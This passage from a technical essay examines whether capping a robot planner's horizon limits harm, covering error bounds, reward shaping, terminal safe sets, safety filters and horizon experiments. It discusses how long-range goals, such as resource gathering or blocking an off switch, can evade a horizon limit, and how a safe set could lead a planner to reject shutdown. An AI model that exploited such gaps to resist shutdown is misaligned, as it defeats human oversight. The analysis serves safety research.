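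The published bound is too optimistic for a planner that carries out only the first action of each plan, which matters for robots. Sikchi and colleagues prove the bound for a machine that carries out all H planned actions before it plans again, which they say keeps the proof simple. But Lowrey and colleagues state a version without model or search errors, 2γ^H ε/(1 − γ^H), for a planner that carries out only the first action.

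A small example shows why. Let γ be 0.95 and H be 2, and let every value estimate be within 1 of the true value. A robot stands one step from a doorway, where it can collect a reward of 37.9 and finish the job. The value function rates the doorway at 38.9 instead of 37.9, and the finished job at −1 instead of 0. Going now scores 0.95 × 37.9 − 0.95² = 35.10. Waiting one step and then going scores 0.95² × 38.9 = 35.11, so the robot waits. The comparison is the same at every later step, so the robot never goes. It loses 0.95 × 37.9 = 36.0, but the published formula puts the maximum loss at 18.5.

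A valid bound follows from an identity in *How to Combine Tree-Search Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Efroni, Dalal and colleagues, 2018). An H-step planner that carries out only its first action behaves like a one-step planner whose value function has gone through H − 1 further Bellman updates. Each update multiplies the largest error by at most γ. Putting the reduced error into the standard bound for a one-step planner, 2γε/(1 − γ), gives 2γ^H ε/(1 − γ). For the robot at the doorway, this bound is 36.1, just above its actual loss. Both formulas weight the error by γ^H, so the conclusion about short horizons stands, but replanning at every step can increase the loss from a given error.

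### Planning without a terminal value

*Model Predictive Control with and without Terminal Weight* (Chen, 2020) states that most widely applied MPC has no terminal cost. Without one, long-run values cannot influence the controller through the end of its plan, but it can still complete tasks far longer than its horizon H by replanning repeatedly.

Grüne and Rantzer worked out when this succeeds. Their condition is roughly that the lowest total cost over the horizon is never more than g + 1 times the cost of the current step, for some constant g. (They write γ for this constant, which has nothing to do with the discount factor.) If the condition holds, the controller's total cost over an unlimited future exceeds the optimum by at most the fraction

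g^H / [ (g + 1)^{H−2} − g^H ]

provided that the denominator is positive. They describe the condition as the stage cost containing enough information about the optimal value. When g is small, the cost of the present step is already a fair guide to how far the machine is from finishing, and a short plan is enough. The horizon needed for any guarantee grows quickly with g. It is 51 steps when g is 10 and 928 when g is 100.

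Their example is a system whose displacement x doubles at every step unless a control u counteracts it. If the stage cost is x², a horizon of two steps is already optimal. If the stage cost also includes u² for control effort, g is 8/3, and the formula requires a horizon of 12 steps to guarantee a cost within 50 percent of the optimum, 16 for 10 percent and 23 for 1 percent.

Grüne and Rantzer do not claim that these figures are the smallest possible, and this example is simple enough to solve exactly. With H = 2, the best control is u = −x, which holds the displacement constant, so the system never reaches the target and the total cost is infinite. With H = 3, the best control is u = −1.5x, which halves the displacement at every step. The total cost is then only 2.3 percent above the optimum, which is what a controller that plans forever would achieve.

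The same thing happens when a robot crosses a warehouse under a penalty for its distance from the far wall. In an empty building, every half-second plan that reduces the penalty brings the robot closer, and several hundred such plans take it to the wall. A short-horizon planner with no terminal value can therefore still complete long tasks, and it can reach a harmful outcome if the stage cost keeps falling along the path there.

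Replanning fails when the machine has to accept a higher cost before it can reach a lower one. If the robot stands in a dead end that opens away from the far wall, every route out first increases its distance to the wall. A planner whose horizon ends before that distance starts to fall will stay where it is. Tasks like this, in which the machine must first move away from its goal to reach it, are called non-greedy. Fetching the tool is similarly difficult, because the robot must give up the immediate reward and three steps of fetching bring nothing in return. Hatch and Boots say short-sightedness is especially pronounced where rewards are rare or the task is to reach a particular goal. In one of Lowrey and colleagues' simulations, a humanoid with a short horizon and no value function sat up quickly but could not find the movements needed to stand.

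The safety argument relies on these failures, because acquiring resources or disabling an off switch usually sets a machine back at first. But the protection depends on the stage cost, which designers often change to help a machine through a non-greedy task.

### Long-run information in the reward

Reward shaping means adding extra rewards that guide an agent towards good states. The extra rewards can easily have unwanted effects. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a soccer-playing agent that earns a bonus for touching the ball and learns to touch it over and over instead of trying to win. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell found a form that avoids this. The designer chooses a potential function Φ, which assigns a number to each state, and adds to the reward for every move

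F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Potential-based shaping gives the agent a bonus for moving to a state with higher potential and takes the bonus away if the agent moves back. According to the summary of the theorem in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), this addition leaves the optimal policy unchanged if the task goes on forever or ends in a state that the agent cannot leave. Engineers therefore have good reason to regard this kind of shaping as harmless.

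A planner with a short horizon is a different case. Adding up F over H steps, with the usual discounting, cancels every potential except the first and the last. Canonaco, Ardon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, write the result as

shaped total = ordinary total + γ^H Φ(s_H) − Φ(s₀)

All the plans start from the same state, so Φ(s₀) does not affect which one is best. The remaining term, γ^H Φ(s_H), enters the score just as a terminal value does. Canonaco and colleagues treat this term as a bias because it can make an agent with a finite horizon prefer a different policy. They also note that the optimal value function is a good choice of potential. With that choice, a planner whose terminal value is zero makes the same decisions as one with an unlimited horizon.

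In the tool example, Φ is 7.74 at the start, 8.15 one step along the way to the tool and 0 once the job is over. A planner with H = 1 and no terminal value now calculates a reward of 0.95 × 8.15 − 7.74 ≈ 0 for setting out and 1 − 7.74 = −6.74 for taking the immediate reward. It therefore sets out, although the tool yields no reward for another five steps.

This planner satisfies Holtman's recursion completely, including V₀(s) = 0, and rewards after step N still don't affect its choice. But the rewards before step N now contain a forecast of what comes later. *EvIL* (2024), a paper on learning from demonstrations, describes potential-based shaping as "reducing the effective planning horizon" of a problem. This means the agent can solve the problem without looking as far ahead, which is the opposite of making it indifferent to distant results.

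The forecast can come from a rough model of the environment. Canonaco and colleagues had an agent navigate eight rooms, and computed the potential by solving a simplified map that showed only the rooms and their connections. A robot's designer could do the same with a floor plan, which would put long-range information into what looked like an ordinary reward function.

A designer who knows the shaping term can correct for it. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that the potential must be zero in the last state of an episode to avoid distorting the total reward. A planner could likewise set the potential to zero at its last simulated step. The shaping terms would then add up to −Φ(s₀) for every plan, so they would not affect which plan the planner chooses.

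This works only if the shaping term is separate from the rest of the reward, and designers don't have to keep it separate. Reinhardt and colleagues describe a standard technique for undiscounted MPC that adds λ(s) − λ(s′) to the stage cost and λ to the terminal cost. The extra terms cancel, so the controller behaves exactly as before. If λ is minus the original terminal cost, the new terminal cost is zero. Any terminal cost can therefore be moved into the stage cost without changing what the machine does, so a zero terminal cost is no evidence that the planner ignores what happens past its horizon.

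Many added rewards do not have the potential-based form. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) examines rewards written by language models, which include bonuses for reaching milestones and penalties for making no progress. These rewards are not guaranteed to leave the optimal policy unchanged. A bonus given at every step is particularly risky because it can favor longer sequences of actions or delaying the end of the task. Even if a planner looks only a second ahead, such a bonus would favor continuing for that second, and would do so again at the next update.

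### What a working limit would have to cover

A limit of T steps works only if the planning horizon H is no greater than T and the terminal value is either zero or an estimate of reward over at most the next T − H steps. *Infinite-Horizon Value Function Approximation for Model Predictive Control* (2025), which uses a neural network as the terminal cost, states that the policy depends on both the horizon and the value function. Someone checking a limit would need to know how the developers trained such a network, including how many steps of reward it predicts. The reward function must also not include any forecast of what happens after T steps. If a higher layer supplies subgoals, the limit must apply to that layer too.

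The search procedure can also let consequences past the horizon affect the robot's plans. TD-MPC2 takes some of its candidate plans from a learned policy. Sikchi and colleagues keep the planner's choices close to those of a learned policy. They weight each plan by its probability under a mixture that includes the policy, multiplied by a factor that rises with the plan's score. If training has taught the policy to pursue long-run reward, the policy will influence the robot's behavior even when the terminal value is zero. To prevent this, developers would have to train the policy under the same horizon limit as the planner.

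Lowering the discount factor γ is weaker than a hard cut-off, because a large enough reward can outweigh any discount. With an exact terminal value, the robot in the tool example stops fetching the tool when γ falls below 0.63. If the tool led to a reward of 1,000 instead of 10, the robot would stop only when γ fell below 0.25. A designer who relies on discounting therefore has to limit the size of rewards too.

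Ordinary engineering favors a γ close to 1. Reinhardt and colleagues interpret 1 − γ as the probability that the machine stops working at each step. For a process that makes one decision an hour and has a 70 percent chance of lasting 20 years, γ is about 0.999998, so a reward ten years away keeps more than 80 percent of its value. A terminal cost can also keep a machine out of states from which it has no safe way to continue, so setting that cost to zero may create a new danger.

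### From optimal planners to trained ones

The Bellman argument applies to a planner with an exact value function, but a trained planner may be more short-sighted. If the robot never found the tool during training, its value function will probably assign values near zero to the states along the way, and the robot will take the immediate reward as though the limit were working. Further training could change that even if H stays the same. A test that finds short-sighted behavior therefore applies, at most, to the version of the value function tested.

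Training doesn't always bring the estimate closer to V\* either. Efroni and colleagues studied a natural method in which the agent plans H steps ahead and follows the resulting policy for m steps. It then updates its estimate from the rewards plus the old estimate for the state it reaches. They constructed a case in which one update multiplies the largest error by γ^m + γ^H, which is 1.81 when γ is 0.95, m is 1 and H is 3. If the agent instead updates from the values that the search has already calculated for the next states, each update multiplies the largest error by at most γ^H.

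That guarantee assumes a separate stored value for every state. Robots have far too many states for this, so they use formulas or neural networks that generalize from some states to others. *The Role of Lookahead and Approximate Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning* (Winnicki and colleagues, 2021) gives a counterexample showing that such results do not carry over directly even to a simple linear formula. Sikchi and colleagues list several other sources of error in learned values, including a tendency to overestimate. Lowrey and colleagues warn that choosing the highest-scoring action can exploit these errors, because the planner will try to reach states that the function overrates.

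The error bounds are also hard to apply to a real machine because they depend on the largest error at any state, and no test can visit every state. The largest errors may well be in situations that never came up in training, such as someone reaching for the off switch. Sikchi and colleagues prove another version in which the model needs to be accurate only on average over the training data, but the planner must then stay close to the situations in that data.

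Even a known bound would limit only how much reward the planner loses. Two plans can earn almost the same total reward even if one leaves the off switch alone and the other blocks it. A proof that a short-horizon planner is nearly optimal therefore does not show which of the two it will carry out.

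## When a short horizon makes a machine dangerous

A planner that ignores everything after its last simulated step does not account for later accidents or later rewards. Control engineers therefore usually treat too short a horizon as a hazard, especially in heavy or fast machines.

### Seeing an obstacle too late

A vehicle moving at speed v that can brake at a rate a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. At 20 m/s, braking at 5 m/s², it needs four seconds and 40 meters.

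Suppose a vehicle is traveling at 20 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s². Its planner simulates one second ahead and requires only that the vehicle hit nothing during that second. The vehicle covers 20 meters in a second, so an obstacle 21 meters ahead has no effect on the plan. If the vehicle starts braking fully at 20 meters, it still hits the obstacle at √(20² − 2 × 5 × 20), or about 14 m/s. It may even wait until the obstacle is 17.5 meters away, which is the distance it covers in one second of full braking. That plan still counts as collision-free, although it ends with the vehicle touching the obstacle at 15 m/s.

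The table shows the last point at which the planner can find a collision-free plan, and how fast the vehicle hits the obstacle if it starts braking there.

| Horizon | Distance from obstacle | Impact speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 17.5 m | 15 m/s |
| 2 s | 30 m | 10 m/s |
| 3 s | 37.5 m | 5 m/s |
| 4 s | 40 m | 0 |

With a two-second horizon, the planner first accounts for the obstacle at 40 meters, which is early enough to stop. But gentle braking is enough to avoid a collision within the next two seconds, so the planner does not require the vehicle to brake as hard as it must to stop in time.

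According to Fraichard's *A Short Paper about Motion Safety* (2007), a horizon as long as the stopping time is enough if nothing else moves. The stopping time is v/a, so a vehicle that can accelerate or brake at 5 m/s² could safely use a one-second horizon at speeds up to 5 m/s. Moving objects make the problem harder. If the vehicle is traveling at 20 m/s and something approaches at 10 m/s on a track with no room to swerve, the vehicle must stop and then reverse at 10 m/s, which requires an initial gap of at least (20 + 10)²/(2 × 5) = 90 meters. Fraichard argues that no fixed horizon is safe in general, because a collision may become unavoidable long before it happens.

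The danger of a short horizon may not show up in a machine's safety record. Fraichard describes an automated wheelchair that ignored collisions more than a set time ahead. Researchers tested it in a railway station without noticeable collision problems. Fraichard conjectures that the wheelchair and similar robots avoided collisions only because people got out of their way.

### Recursive feasibility

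When a vehicle is 30 meters from an obstacle and moving at 20 m/s, its planner can still find a collision-free plan for the next second. But if the vehicle has no room to swerve, nothing it does can prevent a crash. Roboticists call this an inevitable collision state.

A planner has recursive feasibility if finding a plan that meets all its constraints now guarantees that it can find one at every later step. The one-second planner lacks this property because it finds acceptable plans until the vehicle is 17.5 meters away, then finds none. *Safe and Performant Deployment of Autonomous Systems via Model Predictive Control* (2025) explains that MPC does not guarantee recursive feasibility because the planning horizon is typically shorter than the task horizon. A long enough horizon would restore the guarantee, but Lunardi, Fontanari and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Terminal Constraints*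 that designers generally cannot know how long is enough, and that planning that far ahead might take too much computing time.

The difference between a safe plan and an unsafe one can be small. Pek and Althoff, in *Efficient Computation of Invariably Safe States for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, compare two 3.5-second plans for overtaking a car in town. Both are free of collisions, and they end at 10.3 and 11.1 m/s. Only the slower plan leaves the vehicle able to stop without hitting the next car ahead.

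### Requiring every plan to end safely

Engineers can fix this without lengthening H by adding a terminal safe set, a set of states from which a known backup action keeps the machine safe indefinitely. For the vehicle, the backup action is full braking, and the set contains every state in which the obstacle is at least v²/(2a) away. The planner still simulates one second but rejects any plan that ends outside the set.

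*Receding Horizon Control* (Keviczky, 2006) contains the standard proof that requiring each plan to end in the safe set gives recursive feasibility. Suppose the planner has found an H-step plan that ends in the safe set, and the vehicle carries out the first step. The remaining H − 1 steps are still free of collisions and end in the set. Adding one step of the backup action, which keeps the vehicle in the set, makes a new H-step plan that meets every constraint. The planner may find a better plan, but this one is always available, and the same argument applies at every later step.

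With this rule, the obstacle affects the vehicle's plans from 60 meters away, because the vehicle covers 20 meters in a second at full speed and must have 40 left for braking. If it is still at full speed 40 meters away, its only acceptable plan is to brake fully, and it stops just in time. H is still one second, but the effective horizon is now about five seconds because the braking formula adds four.

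The proof holds only if its assumptions about the world are correct. If a wet road reduces the braking rate to 4 m/s², the vehicle needs 50 meters to stop, so a designer has to assume the weakest braking that might occur. *Neural NMPC through Signed Distance Field Encoding for Collision Avoidance* (2025) builds its safe set from a policy of braking as hard as possible to a standstill. The paper notes that this keeps the robot out of states that are unsafe according to its current observation, but does not prove that the controller will always find a plan when observations are noisy or change.

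Traffic requires a more detailed formula. To follow another car safely, Pek and Althoff require a gap of

v²/2a − v_f²/2a_f + vδ

Here v_f is the speed of the car in front, a_f is its strongest braking and δ is the reaction time. If both cars can brake at 5 m/s², the reaction time is 0.3 seconds, and the rear car is travelling at 20 m/s and the front car at 15 m/s, the gap must be at least 23.5 meters. The rule assumes that other drivers obey certain traffic laws, such as not reversing in their lane.

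Some designers use a penalty instead of a firm rule. *Studying the Impact of Semi-Cooperative Drivers on Overall Highway Flow* (2023) adds a penalty to plans whose final speeds would soon lead to a collision. Other terms in the score can outweigh this penalty, so it does not guarantee safety.

Lunardi and colleagues measured the effect of a terminal rule on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a target near a ball and the ground, running each planner from the same 400 starting positions. With no terminal rule and a horizon of 15 steps, or 75 milliseconds, almost 70 percent of the runs ended in a collision or with a joint exceeding its limit. A planner that required the arm to be at rest by the end of every plan never failed, but it was more cautious than necessary. In tests with a longer horizon of 45 steps, the objective it was minimizing was always more than 30 percent above the optimum,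 compared with 15 to 18 percent for planners with less restrictive safe sets. The disadvantage grew quickly at shorter horizons, because the arm had to move slowly enough to stop within the plan.

### Filtering a learned controller

A predictive safety filter applies the same rule to a controller that may have no safety guarantee. In *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018) place the filter between the controller and the machine. When the controller proposes an action, the filter looks for a backup plan that starts with that action, obeys all the constraints and ends in a terminal safe set. If it finds one, the machine carries out the action. Otherwise, the filter looks for the backup plan whose first action is closest to the proposed one. If it finds no new plan that reaches the safe set in time, it follows the rest of the last successful one.

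The controller whose actions the filter checks can be a neural network or even a human driver. When the model of the machine is uncertain, Wabersich and Zeilinger tighten the constraints so that the machine stays safe with a chosen probability. This guarantee doesn't depend on how far ahead the controller plans, because the filter checks each action the same way. A controller that pursues rewards hours away can therefore be used with a filter that simulates only a second or two ahead.

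A safety filter can prevent collisions and still leave the machine stuck. *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies* (Jun and Joa, 2026) tested filters on simulated parking, with a learned policy for each of four parking places. With a filter that followed only the highest-rated policy, the vehicle stopped in front of a wall in all 50 layouts where the wall blocked the way, whether the horizon was one second or two. Jun and Joa's own filter, which considers all four policies together, had no collisions in 100 scenarios at either horizon. The vehicle reached a parking place in 98 of those scenarios with a one-second horizon and in 99 with a two-second horizon.

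The planning problem that Jun and Joa state for this filter has no terminal safe set, but its one-second horizon is much longer than their simulated vehicle needs to stop. The vehicle moves at no more than 3 m/s and can change to any permitted speed in a tenth of a second, so it can stop within 0.3 meters, and the obstacles do not move. Their result does not show that a vehicle that needs four seconds to stop would be safe without a terminal safe set.

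### Safe sets and learned value functions

A terminal safe set and a learned value function both give a short-horizon planner information about what happens after its plan ends. A safe set defined by a braking rule is much easier to check, because an engineer can read the formula, measure the brakes and prove that the rule works at every speed. A learned value function combines everything that brought reward in training into one number, and it may have millions of parameters.

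A safe set only rules plans out. Unlike a terminal value, it cannot make the robot prefer one permitted plan over another because of a distant reward. If the robot in the earlier tool example had a three-step horizon, a terminal value of zero and a rule that it must always be able to stop, it would brake for obstacles that its simulation does not reach, but it would still take the immediate reward instead of fetching the tool.

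Some safe sets are defined by a value function. *Safe and Performant Deployment* uses one that measures whether the machine can keep obeying its constraints, without counting reward. The exact function identifies every state from which the machine can stay safe. Computing it is intractable for most robots, so engineers train neural networks to approximate it.

Lunardi and colleagues trained a network of this kind on 600,000 examples, which took about ten hours to generate. Given the arm's position and direction of movement, the network estimates the highest speed from which the arm can still stop safely within 45 steps. Planners that used this estimate failed less often than the one with no terminal rule, but still failed sometimes. The best of them failed in under 2 percent of runs when the researchers reduced the network's estimate by more than 30 percent as a safety margin.

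The researchers also tested 100,000 states near the edge of the learned set. In almost 1 percent, the solver found no action that would keep the arm inside the set, so the standard proof does not apply. Proving that a learned set is sound is hard because the computation in one common method grows exponentially with the number of neurons. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) adds that recursive feasibility requires successive terminal sets to be compatible and the planner's model to be consistent with the real machine and its sensors.

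Designers also need to consider how their safe set affects whether the planner avoids shutdown. A parked vehicle is safe without power, so a braking rule gives its planner no reason to avoid being switched off. A drone falls without power, so if its safe set consists of hovering and its model includes the off switch, its planner will reject plans in which someone switches it off in the air.

### A force limit that holds at every horizon

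In *Closed-Form Action Projection for Constrained World Model Planning in Robotics*, Bagci, Bi and colleagues (2026) limit how hard a robot arm can push, however far ahead it plans. They simulated an arm that inserts pegs, meshes gears and threads nuts. A TD-MPC2 planner proposes a movement 15 times a second. Before the arm carries it out, a separate layer uses the state of the arm's controller, including its stiffness, speed and last command, to calculate the range of commands that should keep the force below the limit. If the proposal is outside that range, the layer replaces it with the nearest permitted command.

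The researchers trained the planner with H set to 3 and tested it at longer horizons. They ran 640 episodes for each task and horizon, with a force limit of 5 newtons. No episode exceeded the limit at any horizon. The same type of planner, trained and run without the layer, exceeded it in at least 636 of 640 episodes on every task. The table shows the percentage of episodes in which the arm completed the task within the limit.

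| Task | H = 3 | H = 8 | H = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peg insertion | 98.1 | 94.7 | 79.7 |
| Gear meshing | 94.8 | 96.2 | 69.7 |
| Nut threading | 89.2 | 70.2 | 50.6 |

Success generally fell as the horizon grew, although gear meshing improved slightly at a horizon of 8. The models had trained only with three-step plans, so this result does not show that long horizons are bad for assembly work.

The force limit held at every horizon because the layer corrects the command after planning has finished. But the layer is also designed to account for upcoming contact, using a hand-written braking curve that lets the arm move quickly when it is far from a surface and slows it to about 10 millimeters per second just before the peg touches. Without this speed limit, 770 of 1,920 peg episodes broke the force limit. A simpler safeguard, tested on planners trained without the layer, cut the force only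 after a sensor reading came too close to the limit. At least 632 of 640 episodes still exceeded 5 newtons because the arm was already pressing too hard when the safeguard acted.

The evidence comes entirely from simulation. The layer also needs accurate information about the controller. When it used standard controller settings instead of the actual ones, 155 of 1,920 peg episodes broke the limit. Bagci and colleagues leave recursive feasibility to future work, so they have not proved that the arm can always move from a permitted state to another permitted state.

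### Harms with no stopping distance

Separate safeguards can prevent collisions and excessive force at any planning horizon, so the case for limiting the horizon depends on slower harms, such as a machine gathering resources or avoiding shutdown.

The force experiments did not test for those harms. A robot can cover its own stop button or close a door on someone without pushing hard, so a force limit would not prevent a long-range plan made up of gentle movements. Engineers can write a braking rule because physics relates speed to stopping distance, but they have no similar formula for the point at which a machine has gathered too many resources for people to regain control.

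A robot with a short horizon can also miss harm that builds up slowly. Suppose a robot stacks boxes in a corridor and plans one second ahead. No single box does any harm within that second, but the stack eventually blocks a fire exit. A rule against putting boxes near the exit would work at any horizon, but a designer would have to foresee the danger to write it.

A strict limit on the effective horizon would also conflict with terminal safe sets. If nothing more than a second away could influence the vehicle's choice, its designer could not use the four-second braking rule, and the vehicle would hit the obstacle. A usable limit must therefore exempt rules that keep the machine able to stop. The exemption has to be narrow, because a designer could also require every plan to end in a state from which the robot can finish its job by noon. That requirement has the same mathematical form as the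 braking rule, but it would make a planner with a one-second horizon pursue a goal hours away.

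## Experiments that vary the planning horizon

With an exact value function, a planner chooses equally well at any horizon H. Trained value functions contain errors, so only experiments can show how much H matters. Researchers have varied H, or the score a planner gives to the end of its plan, in video games, simulated bodies and a few real robots. They were trying to improve performance, but their results also show how much a limit on H would restrict what a machine takes into account.

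### With and without a value function

For the first version of Dreamer, Hafner and colleagues trained agents on 20 tasks with simulated bodies, such as balancing a pole on a cart or making a one-legged robot hop. The agents saw only camera images. Each episode lasted 1,000 time steps. The standard imagination horizon was 15 predictions of two time steps each, so each imagined sequence covered 3 percent of an episode.

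Hafner and colleagues compared three agents with the same kind of world model at several horizons. The full Dreamer agent trained its actor on the rewards within each simulated sequence plus a learned value for everything afterwards. A second version trained its actor only on the rewards within the sequence. The third agent, PlaNet, had neither an actor nor a value function and searched for a good sequence of actions while acting. The full agent did well even at short horizons, and its performance depended less on the horizon than that of the other two. At a horizon of 20, it beat both alternatives on 16 tasks and tied on the other four.

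The value function made little difference on tasks such as walking, in which a good movement brings reward almost immediately. In the paper's main results, PlaNet scored 945 out of 1,000 for walking and Dreamer scored 962. But on a two-part pendulum that has to swing back and forth before it can stand upright, PlaNet scored 3 and Dreamer 365. On a version of the cart task with rare rewards, PlaNet scored less than 1 and Dreamer 812.

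PlaNet also differs from Dreamer in how it chooses actions, so these gaps are not due to the value function alone. Dreamer without a value function is a fairer comparison, and it too was shortsighted, succeeding only on tasks that reward quick reactions. Neither version of Dreamer simulates anything when it acts, so the experiment varied their horizon only during training.

*Infinite-Horizon Value Function Approximation for Model Predictive Control* describes a similar comparison, made in 2025 on a real robot that planned as it moved. An industrial arm had to move its tip back and forth between two targets, with a thin rod in the way. Two versions of the controller planned half a second ahead, in ten steps of 50 milliseconds. The version with no terminal cost got stuck trying to pass under the rod. The version with a neural network as its terminal cost went over the rod and reached the target.

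Going over the rod is a non-greedy movement because the arm has to move faster and use more torque at first. The controller with the network initially accumulated cost faster than the other controller, and its total was lower only because it reached the target. The terminal cost let it accept a higher cost early on to reduce the total, without planning further ahead.

The network learned from plans of only five steps. In each of 500 rounds, the researchers solved many short planning problems, using the network from the previous round to score the last state of each plan, and then trained the network on the results. In principle, after 500 rounds of five steps, the network's scores could reflect events up to 2,500 steps ahead. Training took 3 hours and 20 minutes without a graphics processor.

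The horizon still made some difference. In a simulation, a controller had to swing up a pendulum with a motor too weak to lift it directly. With the same learned terminal cost throughout, the total cost was 4.57 with a one-step horizon, 4.50 with ten steps and 4.41 with twenty, a drop of 3.5 percent from the shortest horizon to the longest. Longer horizons also helped in 1,000 simulated runs with the arm, because the planning partly corrected for errors in the network.

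The network was reliable only in situations similar to its training, during which the rod's position varied within a 10-centimeter cube and its angle by less than six degrees in each direction. When the researchers held the rod at unfamiliar angles and disturbed the arm, the arm didn't always find a way around it. The arm still obeyed its collision constraints, which the controller enforces separately from the terminal cost.

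### Replacing only the planner's objective

Singh (2026), in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, changed only the formula that scores each plan and kept the same world model and horizon. The test environment, TwoRoom, is a flat arena split into two rooms by a wall with a door. The agent starts in one place and receives a picture of the place it should reach.

The agent's world model, a published reproduction of LeWorldModel, turns each picture into a list of 192 numbers called an embedding. The planner searches for a sequence of five actions, and the environment repeats each action for five steps, so a plan covers 25 steps. The planner scores a plan only by the squared distance between the predicted final embedding and the embedding of the goal picture, so it has a terminal cost and no stage cost.

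Singh took the goals from recorded runs. The agent reached the goal in 94 percent of episodes when the goal was 25 steps further on in the recording, but in only 26 percent when it was 100 steps further on. The model was still useful well beyond 25 steps. Its predictions 75 steps ahead had only 19 percent of the error that would come from assuming nothing had moved. This is some evidence against a short horizon or an inaccurate model as the cause of the drop in success.

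The problem was the planner's score, which was based on the distance between the embeddings of two places. That distance rises with the real distance up to about 80 units, then levels off, and falls beyond about 120 units. The planner could therefore give a better score to a plan that took the agent further from a distant goal. In 26 of the 37 failures with distant goals, the agent finished further from the goal than it had started.

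Singh tried two replacements. The first uses a simple formula to recover the agent's position from an embedding, then scores a plan by the straight-line distance from that position to the goal. The second is a small neural network trained on recorded runs to estimate how many steps apart two pictures are. Singh tested both on the reproduction and on the model released by LeWorldModel's original developers. The table shows the percentage of distant goals the agent reached.

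| World model | Original score | Distance between positions | Estimated number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduction | 26 | 88 | 98 |
| Original developers' model | 14 | 70 | 34 |

All the figures come from the same 50 episodes. With the reproduction, the planner that used the estimated number of steps solved 37 episodes that the original planner had failed, and failed one that the original had solved.

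The estimated number of steps is effectively a value function, because it predicts how much of the task remains after the plan ends. It also accounts for the wall, since the estimate for two places a given distance apart is on average 24 percent higher when the wall lies between them. The network learned to make these estimates without any rewards, only from the order of pictures in a recording.

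The network did worse with the original developers' model, whose predicted embeddings differ more from those of real pictures. The estimate's error was 74 percent greater on predicted embeddings than on embeddings of real pictures. Training on both kinds reduced that gap to 11 percent, but the agent still reached only 34 percent of the distant goals. The model's errors affected the simpler formula less.

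An agent with a more accurate world model did not necessarily reach distant goals more often. Singh lists a one-step prediction error for three models with the original score, and the least accurate reached 80 percent of distant goals, more than either of the others. In that model, the distance between embeddings kept rising with real distance. The models also differed in other ways, so the comparison does not show why this one reached more goals.

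These results come from one toy environment, with one training run per model. The experiment varied the distance to the goal but kept H the same, so it does not test Singh's conclusion that planning no longer depends on the horizon. The recorded runs took 100 steps to reach the distant goals, but with a better terminal cost the agent typically arrived in 24 to 49, so most of these goals were no more than about two plan lengths away. The study shows that a better terminal cost can greatly improve a planner at a fixed horizon, but not that the planner could pursue a goal hundreds of plan lengths away.

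### How deep a tree search needs to go

MuZero's search has no fixed horizon, but researchers can limit the depth of its tree. In *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues trained versions of MuZero on eight tasks with a maximum depth of one, two, three or five steps, or with no limit. They kept the number of simulations the same, and the learned value function still estimated the rewards beyond the depth limit. They then tested how well the resulting policy performed without search.

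Tree depth made little difference in most of the eight tasks. Deeper trees helped overall in four of them, but two steps were enough for reasonable performance even in Go on a small 9 × 9 board and in Sokoban, a puzzle in which one wrong push can make the level unsolvable. In Minipacman, a simplified version of Ms. Pacman, deeper trees made the policy worse.

A separate experiment trained MuZero with its normal search, then tested it without search. In the table, 0 is the score of an untrained agent and 100 is the score of the full program with search.

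| Task | Effect of deeper trees in training | Score with no search in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Acrobot (two-part pendulum) | better | 33 |
| 9 × 9 Go | better | 56 |
| Sokoban | better | 88 |
| Ms. Pacman | better | 93 |
| Humanoid standing up | none detected | 88 |
| Cheetah running | none detected | 95 |
| Hero (an Atari game) | none detected | 100 |
| Minipacman | worse | 97 |

The median score without search was 90, so a horizon limit imposed on a finished agent would have had little effect on most of these tasks. The exceptions are the pendulum and Go, where a limit would have reduced performance considerably. Search mattered much more during training. When the agent learned from one-step lookahead and chose all its actions without search, its median score was only 47.

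Training can also be effective with little search. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that MuZero learned an effective policy for Ms. Pacman with only six simulations per move, fewer than the number of possible actions, though it did much better with more.

MuZero's model trains on five-step sequences, but its search can look further ahead. Each simulation can make the search tree one step deeper, so the 50 simulations that Hamrick and colleagues used in Atari could in principle look 50 steps ahead, and the 150 they used in Go could look 150 moves ahead. Real searches are shallower because they explore many lines of play.

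Hamrick and colleagues also found that a value function can mislead a search. They replaced MuZero's usual search with one that tries every action and picks the one with the highest estimated value. Performance collapsed, even when a perfect simulator replaced the learned model. The value function was probably least accurate for actions that the policy rarely takes, which the new search no longer avoided. A shallow planner with a value function may therefore also need a learned policy to guide it toward actions whose values it can estimate more accurately.

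These tasks may have been too easy to show the benefits of deep planning. Hamrick and colleagues suggest that many popular test environments do not require sophisticated reasoning. Their experiments also used one task at a time, mostly with little randomness and little hidden information. A robot in a cluttered building might depend more on deep search.

### When training raises the terminal cost

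In the experiments with the arm and TwoRoom, the researchers added a terminal cost to the planner. Cai, Vamvoudakis and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Matching Model Predictive Control for Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Humanoid Locomotion*, simulated the Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid robot, with a controller that already had one. At the end of each plan, the controller penalizes the difference between the robot's predicted state and a reference state. Engineers normally choose the weights of these penalties by hand, but here training adjusted them.

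In training, the robot first walks for 600 steps while the computer records its states, commands and costs. For each sampled moment, the computer then adds up the discounted costs for the rest of the recording. It also calculates the cost that the controller's formula gives for the same commands over its much shorter horizon. Finally, it adjusts the weights and parts of the controller's model to bring the two figures closer.

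A short plan omits most of the later costs, and one way to account for them is to penalize the plan's final state more heavily. In Cai and colleagues' work, the terminal weights, which set this penalty, rose significantly during training while the planning horizon, H, stayed the same. They say this compensates for the short-sightedness of a finite horizon, and they list reduced short-horizon bias among the method's benefits. They wanted this effect, but training produced the higher weights without anyone having to choose them.

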